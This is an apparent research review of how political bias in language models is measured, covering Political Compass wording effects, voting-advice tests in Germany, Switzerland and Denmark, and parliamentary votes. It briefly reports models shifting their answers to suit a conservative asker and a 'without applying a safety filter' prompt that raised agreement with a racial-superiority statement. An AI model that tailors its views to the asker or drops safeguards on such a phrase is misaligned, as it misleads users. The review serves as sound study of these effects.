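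Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers cannot justify drawing conclusions about a model from a side it takes only when forced. This is a strong objection to using the test to predict what users will see, since a user who asks the same question without forcing a choice may get a balanced essay. It is a weaker objection to claims about which way a model leans, since forced answers, like the forced picks in the midterm races, can show the direction of a lean but not its strength.

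Missing answers are also much less of a problem with newer models than they were in 2024. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three questionnaires, including the compass test, and only 6.8% of the first-round answers were unusable. But a model that readily picks an option when instructed to might still have presented both sides without that instruction.

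### How far wording moves the dot

Each prompt in these studies begins with a question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition?" Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of this question that meant nearly the same and gave them to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that had answered most reliably. Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective", but −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the statements. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 and −1.9 when asked how it "perceives" them to −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion.

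Both moves cover about three points, which Röttger and colleagues note is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass website's own map for the 2020 election. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the website placed two bitter opponents less than three points apart on axes 20 points long. This makes it hard to know how much political difference a distance on the map represents.

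The answers to individual statements were less stable than the overall position. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, depending on the version of the question, and Mistral did so on 14. For instance, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten versions.

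*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on the same ten versions. It also varied the sampling settings, which control how a model picks among likely next words. The settings barely changed the scores, but the wording strongly affected the economic axis and affected the social axis less consistently. On 8 Values, a similar online test with four axes, wording affected every score.

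Kamal and colleagues then trained the models further on eight sets of text, four political and four neutral. The scores shifted about as often after the neutral text as after the political text. Kamal and colleagues point out that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so a test on which models appear to do so may not measure political views. This is a good argument, but the tests of statistical significance show only that the shifts were not due to chance, not how large they were. The contrast with people is also weaker than Kamal and colleagues suggest, because survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers depend somewhat on wording.

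To account for this instability, Debevc and colleagues averaged each model's results over 300 sampled combinations of language, instruction wording, introductory text, answer labels and order of options. The 14 languages included French, German, Slovenian and Persian. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the four options, so the score did not depend on which option the model picked.

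Language was one of the largest influences, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. These figures describe typical variation, whereas Röttger and colleagues reported the distance between the two most extreme of ten wordings, so comparing the two does not show that newer models are more stable. Changing the role a model is given can shift its scores much more. Gemma 3 12B had an average economic score of −2.7 with no role, −7.4 when told to answer as a Marxist and +6.9 when told to answer as a believer in laissez-faire.

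Debevc and colleagues conclude that one run of the test is an unreliable estimate of a model's position. The larger models still scored as left-libertarian when averaged over all the combinations. Letting a model write before choosing can also change the result. Qwen 3 models, from Alibaba, scored a third of a point further left with their reasoning mode on than with it off. Answers written with reasoning were nearly two points further left and about one and a half points more libertarian than direct multiple-choice answers, but that comparison uses only 12 matching prompts per model.

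### Agreeing with everything

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, can also give a respondent a political score. Törnberg and Schimmel coded all 62 statements by hand and found that agreeing is right-wing or authoritarian on 36, left-wing or libertarian on 20, and neither on six. A respondent who ticks "agree" every time would score +1 on each of the 36, −1 on each of the 20 and 0 on the other six, for a total of +16. The average over 62 statements is +0.26, slightly right of centre on a scale from −2 to +2.

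The website's own weights concentrate this effect on one axis. According to Debevc and colleagues, agreement points left on half of the 18 economic statements and right on the other half, so a habit of agreeing cancels out. On the social axis the split is 31 to 12. Judging by the wording, the 31 are the authoritarian statements, for example that the most important thing for children to learn is to accept discipline. Strong agreement with everything should therefore produce an economic score of about 0 and a social score of about +4.4, while strong disagreement with everything should produce about −4.4. (The paper gives +4.36 for strong *disagreement*, but this sign appears to be a mistake.)

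Some evidence suggests that models agree too readily. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support and that government should take more responsibility for ensuring everyone is provided for. Someone could hold both views, but a respondent that tends to agree with any statement would give the same answers.

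One of the introductory texts that Debevc and colleagues tried told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this moved all 12 model versions tested towards the authoritarian end, by between 0.6 and 3.1 points, and changed their economic scores by at most 0.8 points. Agreement rose sharply with the statement that "our race" has many superior qualities, and almost as much with the one about astrology. A shift towards authoritarian politics would not explain the increase on astrology, so a general increase in agreement is the likelier explanation. It would also explain why the economic scores barely moved.

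Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the imbalance makes left-wing results more convincing. All six of their models scored left of centre, between −0.42 and −1.23 on a scale from −2 to +2. If the models also tended to agree with statements, that tendency moved their scores to the right, and they must lean further left than their scores indicate.

The argument works only for models that agree more than they disagree. A habit of disagreeing would push the social score in the libertarian direction, and the effect is large enough that it could account for the libertarian scores models usually get. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), 24 models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. A model that disagreed with every statement would get roughly the same social score, but not the same economic score.

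Some models switch from agreeing to disagreeing when the format changes. Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral and GPT-3.5 to write short pieces, such as blog posts, taking a clear stance on each statement. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the written pieces. They did not switch the other way on any statement. Most changes on social statements were towards the libertarian side, and most on economic statements were towards the right. A general tendency to disagree would explain the libertarian shift but not the rightward one, because agreement and disagreement balance on the economic axis.

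A researcher can separate a model's social lean from a habit of disagreeing by scoring the authoritarian and libertarian statements separately and averaging the results. A model that disagrees with everything gives the libertarian answer to 100% of the authoritarian statements and 0% of the libertarian ones, which averages to 50%, the same as chance. Debevc and colleagues calculated their social shares this way. The largest Gemma and Qwen models still gave libertarian answers about 70% of the time, so at least for them, a habit of disagreeing does not fully explain the social lean.

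### Is the direction real?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that much of the questionnaire research uses poor methods, but argues that so many studies would not agree if the left lean did not exist. Agreement among studies is weaker evidence when they share the same flaws. All 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed tested some version of GPT-3.5, and most of them forced it to pick an answer. Similar results from other models and other questionnaires would be more persuasive.

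Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, supply both. They gave 26 models the compass test, 8 Values and SapplyValues, ten times each. SapplyValues, another online test, has separate axes for state authority and cultural progressivism, which the compass test combines. On the compass, 25 of the 26 models were left-libertarian. The exception, Command R from the Canadian company Cohere, was economically left and very slightly authoritarian.

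The table gives average scores for seven of the models. Negative economic scores are left-wing on both tests. Negative scores on the compass's social axis and SapplyValues' authority axis are libertarian.

| Model | Compass: economic | Compass: social | SapplyValues: economic | SapplyValues: authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | −3.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | −2.0 | +1.7 |
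| Claude 4 Sonnet | −4.6 | −5.5 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −3.8 | −4.3 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | −2.8 | −4.9 | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 | −2.8 | +0.1 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | +1.5 | −4.4 |

Nearly all the models are economically left on both tests. Grok 4 is the only one of the 26 on the right in SapplyValues, and on the compass it is barely left of centre. The results on liberty differ more, with 25 models libertarian on the compass but 21 on the authoritarian side of SapplyValues, none of them by much more than two points.

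Sakhawat and colleagues explain this with correlations across the models. The compass's social score barely correlates with SapplyValues' authority score (0.05) but correlates fairly strongly with its progressivism score (−0.64). For language models, the vertical axis of the compass seems to reflect attitudes to matters such as sex, religion and the family much more than attitudes to state power. The exact correlations are not very reliable, because there are only 26 models and Grok is far from the rest on authority, but "socially liberal" still describes these results better than "libertarian" does.

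Sakhawat and colleagues also found that differences between models accounted for about 96% of the variation in social scores and 90% in economic scores, with repeated runs of the same model accounting for the rest. This shows that the scores are not random. If a model picked options at random, its economic score would vary by about two points from run to run, but none of the 26 models' economic scores varied by as much as one point.

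Every run of a test used the same forced-choice prompt, so the experiment cannot establish the paper's conclusion that a model's political position is not an artefact of prompting. A model could give nearly identical answers ten times and quite different ones after a small change of wording, as GPT-3.5 and Mistral did.

Faulborn and colleagues added political questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, to the compass statements. They argue that the compass's makers have documented little about how they developed or tried out the statements, and that some statements are loaded or have nothing to do with politics. They also varied the phrasing, writing a reworded version and a politically opposite version of every statement and asking each of the three versions in ten ways. They put the resulting 30 variants of each statement to 11 models three times,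 mostly allowing free-text answers. A trained classifier labelled the 88,110 responses, and they discarded about a third because the classifier was not confident enough.

Their measure of lean is (*R* − *L*) / 2. *R* is the share of right-wing statements a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and *L* is the same difference for left-wing statements. Lean runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has *R* = 1 and *L* = 1, so acquiescence cancels out and its lean is 0. If a model agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and 30% of right-wing ones and disagrees with the rest, *L* is 0.6, *R* is −0.4 and its lean is −0.5.

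That is roughly where the most left-leaning models in the study scored on each axis. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and no model was clearly on the right. The compass statements made GPT-3.5 look further left than the World Values Survey questions did, and they exaggerated the cultural lean of some other models. Asking the questions differently changed the scores, but the models trained to follow instructions stayed on the left. These models are now old, and current ones may lean by a different amount. But the direction held across 30 variants and on the World Values Survey questions, which are much better established than the compass.

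### Rankings, distances and everyday use

The compass is less reliable for ranking models than for finding their general direction. Faulborn and colleagues compared the order of their 11 models on the two questionnaires using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.71 on the economic axis, which means that the questionnaires put about 47 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order, and 0.60 on the cultural axis, which means about 44 pairs. Models that are far apart on the compass will usually be in the same order on another test, but models that are close together may well swap places. For example, GPT-4o is to the right of Claude 4 Sonnet on the compass's economic axis but to the left of it on the economic axis of SapplyValues.

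A compass score cannot show how far a model is from the public, because (0, 0) is the midpoint of the test's scale, not the public's average position. Debevc and colleagues note that the test has been online since 2001, apparently without substantial revision. Some of its statements may have divided the parties then but attract broad agreement now. Even if a representative sample of the public took the test, the distance between their scores and the model's would be hard to interpret, because reversing about one answer moves the economic score by a point.

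The score is also a poor predictor of what a model will do in other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models judge the political slant of about 1,000 news articles. A model's economic position explained less than 1% of the variation in its errors on economic news. Debevc and colleagues found that political roles that moved models several points on the compass only modestly changed how the same models identified hate speech. The compass score itself also depends on who seems to be asking. Five of the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved to the right of centre when the prompt came from a self-described conservative Republican.

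## Which parties do models match in voting-advice tests, and does the match predict their votes?

Voting-advice tests compare a user's answers with parties' answers to the same statements and report a percentage of agreement with each party. Unlike the political compass, they do not rely on their makers' judgement of which answers count as left-wing. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond prompt brittleness*, prefer these tests for language models partly for this reason and partly because the statements concern practical policies. But a high percentage can have several causes, some of which have little to do with the respondent's politics.

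### How the Wahl-O-Mat calculates agreement

Germany's federal agency for civic education, the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, publishes a Wahl-O-Mat before each major election. Parties and users respond to 38 statements with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". The agency's *Rechenmodell* (2022) gives a party two points for matching the user's answer, one point if only one of them is neutral, and none if one agrees and the other disagrees. The party's percentage is its points divided by the maximum available. Users can double the weight of a statement, which doubles both its points and its maximum, or skip it, which removes it from the calculation.

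Here is an invented test with four statements and two parties.

| Statement | Left-wing party | Right-wing party | Respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax air travel more | agree | disagree | agree |
| Cap rents | agree | disagree | agree |
| Raise the minimum wage | agree | neutral | neutral |
| Build nuclear power stations | disagree | agree | disagree |

The left-wing party gets 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 of 8 points, or 88%. The right-wing party gets 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 points, or 25%. If the respondent doubles the weight of the minimum wage, the scores become 8 of 10 (80%) and 4 of 10 (40%).

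Suppose another respondent answers "neutral" throughout. The left-wing party gets 4 of 8 points (50%) and the right-wing party gets 5 (63%), so this respondent appears to lean right without expressing any opinion. In general, if a party is neutral on a share *n* of the statements, its score with such a respondent is (1 + *n*)/2. This score is highest for the parties that are neutral most often and never falls below 50%, so a score well under 50% requires outright disagreement.

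Matching one party also raises a model's score with every party that gives similar answers, so high scores with three left-wing parties are closer to one finding than to three. Suppose a green party gives the same answers as the left-wing party in the table, except that it is neutral on rents. A respondent who copies the left-wing party gets 100% with it and 88% with the green party. The agreement between any two parties also limits how far a model's scores with them can differ. If two parties are 15 points short of full agreement with each other, a model that falls 20 points short with one can fall at most 35 points short with the other.

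### Party matches in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark

In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2021 election soon after the chatbot's release. ChatGPT agreed most with the Greens (72.4%), followed by the Left (67.1%) and the centre-left SPD (64.5%). Its agreement was 55.3% with both the liberal FDP and the centre-right CDU/CSU, and 38.2% with the far-right AfD.

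The researchers repeated the test five times, once unchanged and once each with the statements reordered, negated, translated or put more formally. The Greens came first or joint first every time, and the AfD always came last. Even in the unchanged repeat, the Greens' score fell by 6.6 percentage points (five of the 76 points available), so a lead of a few percentage points over another party means little.

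ChatGPT again matched the green party best on the 30 statements of the Dutch StemWijzer, at 47%, ahead of the Socialists and the Labour Party at 40% each. These percentages would correspond to 14 and 12 matching answers.

Hartmann and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with the German electorate. They divided each party's agreement score by the sum of all six scores and treated the result as the probability of voting for that party. By this measure, ChatGPT favoured the Left by 13.7 percentage points more than German voters did. The raw agreement scores are better evidence, because this calculation exaggerates support for any small party. A respondent equally close to all six parties would have a 16.7% probability of choosing each. The Left had won only about 5% of the six parties' vote, so that respondent would seem to favour it by 11 points more than voters did.

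Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five open models the voting-advice test for the 2024 European election. Llama 3 70B, which had the strongest party matches, scored an 88% match with the Greens and a 21% match with the AfD when tested in German. The smaller models had more moderate scores, and on average the Greens again came first and the AfD last.

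Just before the federal election of February 2025, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1 (*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, 2025). They asked about each of the 38 statements five times and scored the answers with the official formula, including double weights. The BSW party, in the table below, combines left-wing economics with restrictive views on immigration.

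| Party | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 (Llama version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.7% | 77.5% | 70.2% |
| Greens | 79.6% | 84.8% | 73.6% |
| SPD | 75.3% | 86.3% | 68.1% |
| BSW | 65.1% | 67.5% | 56.8% |
| CDU/CSU | 47.5% | 45.2% | 49.4% |
| FDP | 40.6% | 43.5% | 51.9% |
| AfD | 26.9% | 25.4% | 32.2% |

In every model, all three main left-wing parties score at least 16 points higher than the CDU/CSU. The order within the left is much less certain. GPT-4o's score with the Left varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so the Left's one-point lead over the Greens doesn't show which party GPT-4o is closer to. The paper also contains some slips, such as a stated average of 33% for the AfD when the three scores average 28%.

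These are not quite default answers, because Dormuth and colleagues had to tell DeepSeek V3 to take the role of a voter, and sometimes had to ask GPT-4o to behave like a human, before the models would take sides.

Newer models have produced a milder result in Denmark. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes tests from February and March 2026 on models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers used statements from Danish candidate tests, which compare voters with individual candidates, and placed the models' answers on an economic and a social axis. All the models were in the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. The announcement describes these positions without giving each model's score, so readers cannot tell from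 it whether the lean has weakened since 2025. The Social Democrats are one of Denmark's largest parties, so a position near theirs is little evidence of radicalism.

### What the percentages depend on

The language of the questions can change how often a model takes a side. Rettenberger and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B took sides on most statements in German but was neutral on nearly all of them in English, and they could not obtain party scores for the English answers. The likely cause is that post-training made the model cautious mainly in English, although the experiment does not test this. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly about model size, used a hand-translated Wahl-O-Mat. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites that study for a shift of 3.5 points between German and English.

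Kurtulus and Kruspe found a much larger language effect in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, where they put the 2025 statements to GPT-3.5 and two other models 100 times each. GPT-3.5's agreement with the Greens rose from 58% in English to 84% in German. But its agreement with the CDU/CSU also rose, from 26% to 45%, as did its agreement with the AfD, from 11% to 26%.

The model could have moved closer to both the AfD and the Greens by giving fewer neutral answers, but not by moving to the left. Kurtulus and Kruspe count only identical answers as agreement, so a neutral answer matches almost no party, while "agree" matches every party that agrees. The official rule would give one point for most of those neutral answers, so replacing one with "agree" would raise some parties' scores and lower others'. Percentages from the two scoring methods are therefore not comparable, even when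 they come from the same 38 statements.

Kurtulus and Kruspe also count a refusal as disagreement with every party. This mostly affected Grok 3 mini, which gave several non-answers in English on religion in the constitution, work permits for asylum seekers and the right to strike. Grok 3 mini still matched the Greens (66%) and the SPD (63%) best in that test.

The choice of statements has a more predictable effect. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, a group of 10 to 25 mostly young people drafts around 100 statements from the parties' programmes, with help from political scientists and other specialists. After the parties answer, a statistical check removes statements that do not separate them well enough, and the final 38 come from the rest. This suits a tool for choosing between parties, but it leaves out matters on which the parties agree. A model that agrees with the AfD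 on 27% of Wahl-O-Mat statements would probably agree with it on a larger share of everything a parliament decides.

A different set of 38 statements might also give different scores. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues address this in *GermanPartiesQA* by pooling 418 statements from eleven elections between 2021 and 2023, ten of them state elections.

Issue weights have little effect on the scores in the agency's worked example, where the user gives double weight to seven of the 36 statements answered. Removing the weights changes no party's score by more than four percentage points and leaves the parties in the same order. Weights could not plausibly close the gap of about 50 points between GPT-4o's scores with the Greens and the AfD.

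The most serious objection to a single match percentage is that it combines issues on which a model may lean in opposite directions. Ceron and colleagues sorted voting-advice statements into policy categories and, according to Barmettler's summary, found that models gave left-leaning answers on the environment and welfare but right-leaning ones on law and order. A Wahl-O-Mat with more questions about policing and fewer about climate would therefore make the same model look less left-wing. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but Barmettler reports similar unevenness in newer ones. On the Swiss questionnaire, the newer models were significantly left of parliament in nine of 13 policy areas, but not in the other four, which included security.

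### From a questionnaire to real referendums

Barmettler, an independent researcher, asked whether models whose questionnaire answers resemble those of left-wing parties would also vote with them. Switzerland suits this test because its citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year and its parties publish a recommendation on each proposal.

Barmettler tested models on the 2023 parliamentary election version of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice test. The models were given its 75 questions in German, with arguments for and against each, and Barmettler analysed the 67 that did not involve dividing up a budget. One question is whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The options are "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no", scored 100, 75, 25 and 0. To compare 66 models with 184 members of parliament, Barmettler built a two-dimensional political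 map from the members' answers and placed the models on it.

All 66 models were in one small region of the political map, left of the average member of parliament. Neither the developer's country nor whether the model was open made a detectable difference. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. But their average position on the map was closest to two parties in the middle, the Green Liberals and the Centre, so "left-wing" would be too strong a description.

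For the second test, Barmettler used 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models received the official voter information booklet and had to answer "yes" or "no". The main comparison used only the booklet's summary, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides most often in the *Washington Post*'s test, declined 98% of these questions, leaving eight models.

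On the referendums, the models as a group no longer agreed most with the left. Five of the eight agreed most with the Centre, and Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals. The models had been four points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre on Smartvote, but were 22 points closer to the Centre on the referendums.

Barmettler summarises the change with a rank correlation between a party's position from left to right and a model's agreement with it, which is −1 if agreement falls with every step to the right and +1 if it rises with every step. The correlation averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. The left-wing pattern was therefore lost on the referendums, but a right-wing one is not proven, because none of the eight positive or flat referendum correlations was significant on its own.

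Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large voted "no" on most of the 48 proposals, and "yes" on only three and eight respectively. Their "no" votes did not favour either side. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals for which "yes" was the progressive answer and 94% of those for which it was the conservative one. For Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%. Barmettler calls this an aversion to change.

The language of the question affected some models' votes much more than others. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on 58% and Mistral on 50%. Llama voted "yes" on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Mistral's "yes" share rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. The 82% is uncertain because Mistral declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions,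 and counting those as "no" would reduce it to about 48%.

The models answered differently in German and French, but the differences did not match how German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland voted. The models seem to have processed the two languages differently without imitating the voters who speak them, although with 48 votes the test had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate relationship.

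### Are models centrists when they vote?

Barmettler's explanation is that models favour progressive principles but become cautious when a specific bill has costs. This fits Grok and Mistral fairly well, but it fits the design of the experiment less well, because the questionnaire's minimum wage of 4,000 francs is already a specific policy. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments against each proposal, while the booklet summaries used in the main comparison did not. If counterarguments made models cautious, they should have been more cautious on the questionnaire than on the referendums.

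All eight models moved away from the left, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible for that number of models. Without the two that habitually voted "no", the remaining six moves in the same direction would still give a p-value of about 0.03. But these tests treat the models as independent, and all of them voted on the same 48 proposals. If those proposals happened to suit the centrist parties, all the models would shift together.

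Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the Smartvote map did not predict how it voted (correlation −0.25). But the eight models compared had nearly the same position, so even a strong relationship would have been hard to detect.

The referendums offer two options instead of four, so they allow no small disagreements. Smartvote (2026) bases agreement on the total distance between two people's answers. Barmettler squares the distances, which makes small disagreements count for less, but found nearly the same order of parties without squaring.

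Moving to two answer options can in principle change which party a model is closer to, although Barmettler asserts that it can only lower agreement, not reverse its direction. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" on two questions where a left-wing party answers "rather no", and "yes" on one question where a centrist party answers "no". It matches both parties on everything else. With squared distances, the left-wing party is closer, with a penalty of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 compared with 1 for the centrist party. With only two options, the centrist party is closer, with one mismatch compared with two. Nothing shows that this caused the Swiss result, and Barmettler acknowledges that scale effects are hard to separate from real changes. Rescoring the Smartvote answers as plain "yes" or "no" would help to settle the question.

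Models gave the same answers on 81% to 96% of the votes whether they were given the summary, a longer description or the government's full booklet, which suggests that the amount of information had little effect. Grok was the main exception, voting "yes" on 25% of the proposals with the full text instead of 6%. The official wording could still have affected the answers, because all three versions came from the same government publication. The models agreed with the government's recommendation 48% to 89% of the time, and the centrist models agreed with it about as often as they agreed with the Centre.

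**Knowledge of the results.** GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 in which the winners got 55% or less. Coin tosses would match at least 12 of those 13 results about once in 600 attempts, so GPT-5.4 may well have recalled results from its training text.

Barmettler tested whether models matched less often on referendums held after their release and found no significant drop. The two models with reported figures had only eight such referendums each, too few to detect anything but a very large drop. Command A's matches fell from 80% to 75% and Llama's from 75% to 63%. Barmettler adds that a model relying on memory should answer consistently across languages. Mistral and Llama did not, but GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly consistent.

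Memory of past results alone could lead some models to agree most with parties near the centre. A model that repeated every result would agree with each party exactly as often as that party had recommended the winning side, and parties near the middle tend to do that more often than parties at either end. Barmettler is therefore mistaken in arguing that even perfect recall could not explain the shift towards the centre, since remembering a result does not determine which party a model matches.

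The habit of voting "no" has a similar effect. A model that rejects everything agrees with a party as often as that party recommends "no", and Barmettler notes that left-wing parties recommend change unusually often. Models that rely on recall and models that vote cautiously could thus show the same centrist profile despite behaving quite differently, and neither would need to hold centrist opinions.

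The Swiss result makes it unsafe to predict a model's votes from its party match. The contrast Aldahoul and colleagues found between models' survey answers and their responses to bills in Congress supports the same conclusion. To show that models become centrists when they vote, researchers would need proposals too recent for any model to know the result, a neutral text in place of the government's, and the same answer options in both tests. They could use parliamentary voting records to extend the comparison to countries without referendums.

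### Recommending a party to someone else

Unlike when it answers a questionnaire, a model that advises voters well sets its own opinions aside and matches the voter's views to the parties' positions. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested how well Gemini 3 Flash does this, using survey data from 6,022 people who reported their vote after Germany's 2025 election.

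Gemini received each person's opinions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection, on a scale from 1 to 11, and a rating from 1 to 5 of how important each issue was to them. It did not receive the person's age, education or actual vote. Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini's recommendations with those of a standard matching rule, which takes the parties' positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill survey of experts. The rule multiplies the distance between voter and party on each issue by the issue's importance, adds up the results, and picks the party with the smallest total.

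Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the voters, compared with 19% to 20% under the matching rule and the 15% who reported voting for it. It recommended the Left to under 2%, compared with 5% under the rule. If Gemini had imposed the preferences that models show when they answer the Wahl-O-Mat themselves, one would expect nearly the opposite.

Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the rule had matched with the CDU/CSU or FDP. When Gemini steered people away from the Left after the rule had matched them with it, it mostly recommended the SPD. Gemini therefore usually chose the same side of politics as the rule, but often a different party within it. Chance does not explain the pattern, since 85% of people got the same recommendation in a second run and the parties' overall shares were almost identical.

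Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. Even a small difference in placement can change the recommendation, as an invented example shows. A voter places herself at 6 on taxes, 10 on immigration and 8 on climate, and rates their importance at 3, 5 and 3. The CDU/CSU is at 7, 8 and 8, and the AfD is at 7, 11 and 10. Multiplying each distance from the voter by the issue's importance gives totals of 3 + 10 + 0 = 13 for the CDU/CSU and 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 for the AfD, so the rule recommends the CDU/CSU, which has the lower total. If an adviser placed the CDU/CSU at 7 on immigration instead of 8, its total would rise to 18 and the rule would recommend the AfD.

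Models sometimes misstate party positions. Dormuth and colleagues checked Wahl.Chat, a German election tool that runs on a GPT-4 model and draws on the parties' programmes. Its account of a party's position differed from the party's own Wahl-O-Mat answer in 25% of cases, usually because one of the two was neutral. In about 6% of cases, the two were direct opposites. For example, Wahl.Chat reported that the FDP opposed allowing new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels, when the party supported allowing them. A rival tool, Wahlweise, differed from the parties' answers in more than half of cases.

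The Danish researchers had models answer the questions themselves and recommend parties to fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers. The models' own answers were in the centre or on the left, but their recommendations did not simply favour centrist and left-wing parties. According to the University of Copenhagen, they recommended three parties far too often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the economically liberal Liberal Alliance. Some models never gave the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

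Asking a chatbot directly which parties it would recommend can produce a different ranking from its voting-advice results. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (Haman and Školník, 2024) reports average recommendation scores from a German test for the 2024 European election. The Greens scored 8.1 and the AfD 2.1, much as the Wahl-O-Mat results would suggest, but the Left scored only 5.5, below the SPD and CDU at about 7 and the FDP at 6.4. A model that matches the Left on most policies may still give it a weak recommendation.

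Some assistants decline to recommend a party. In January 2026, the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) asked five assistants about Spanish voters' main concerns, requesting a party recommendation with each question. ChatGPT and Grok named parties, and the other three stayed neutral. Before Hungary's 2026 election, researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs, each matching one party's own positions. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) concludes that neither system gave reliable guidance.

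Atkinson and Saproza are more hopeful because they also compare Gemini's advice with how people voted without it. For just over half of the 6,022 people, the party Gemini recommended was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. The gains were largest among people with little education or interest in politics, who rarely use conventional voting-advice tests. But three issues are a narrow basis for judging a vote, and someone who had rejected the AfD over its conduct or candidates would count as having chosen badly.

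## Does the lean hold in parliamentary votes and in countries outside the West?

The Swiss study's 48 referendums are a small sample, and some models may have memorized the results. Parliaments vote far more often, mostly on proposals that get little public attention. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,701 motions from the Dutch lower house, 10,584 from the Norwegian parliament and 2,480 from the Spanish Congress, and records how 15 Dutch, nine Norwegian and ten Spanish parties voted.

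### From motions to a political map

A motion asks the government to do something or states a view. Chen and colleagues included every motion that came to a vote in the period they covered, so nobody had to decide which issues mattered. They kept only the clauses that propose something, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. They told the model to answer only "for" or "against", though in the Spanish version it could also abstain.

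The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and six small open models on votes from all three parliaments, plus a Norwegian and a Spanish model on votes from their own countries. All of these models are old or small by 2026 standards, so current models may vote differently.

Chen and colleagues placed models and parties on one map using the Chapel Hill expert scores for parties, which run from 0 (left, or socially liberal) to 10 (right, or traditional). They used partial least squares, a form of regression, to find the weighted sums of parties' votes that best track these scores. They checked the formula by leaving out one party at a time, and report that votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the scores. They then applied the formula to the models' votes.

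In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, close to the centre. On the social axis they scored about 5 to 6, near the Christian democratic parties, while the green and social-liberal parties scored 1 to 2. These Dutch scores don't support Chen and colleagues' description of the models in all three countries as socially progressive. On the Norwegian map, the models are closer to the left-wing parties. In Spain they fall between the moderate left and the centre, far from the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox.

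The lean is clearer in simple agreement rates. On Dutch votes, the models often agreed with left-wing parties such as the Socialists and the Party for the Animals, and agreed least with the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy. On Norwegian votes, they agreed most with the Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens, moderately with Labour, and least with the Conservatives and the Progress Party. Agreement also fell from left to right in the Spanish results, and the two national models followed the same pattern.

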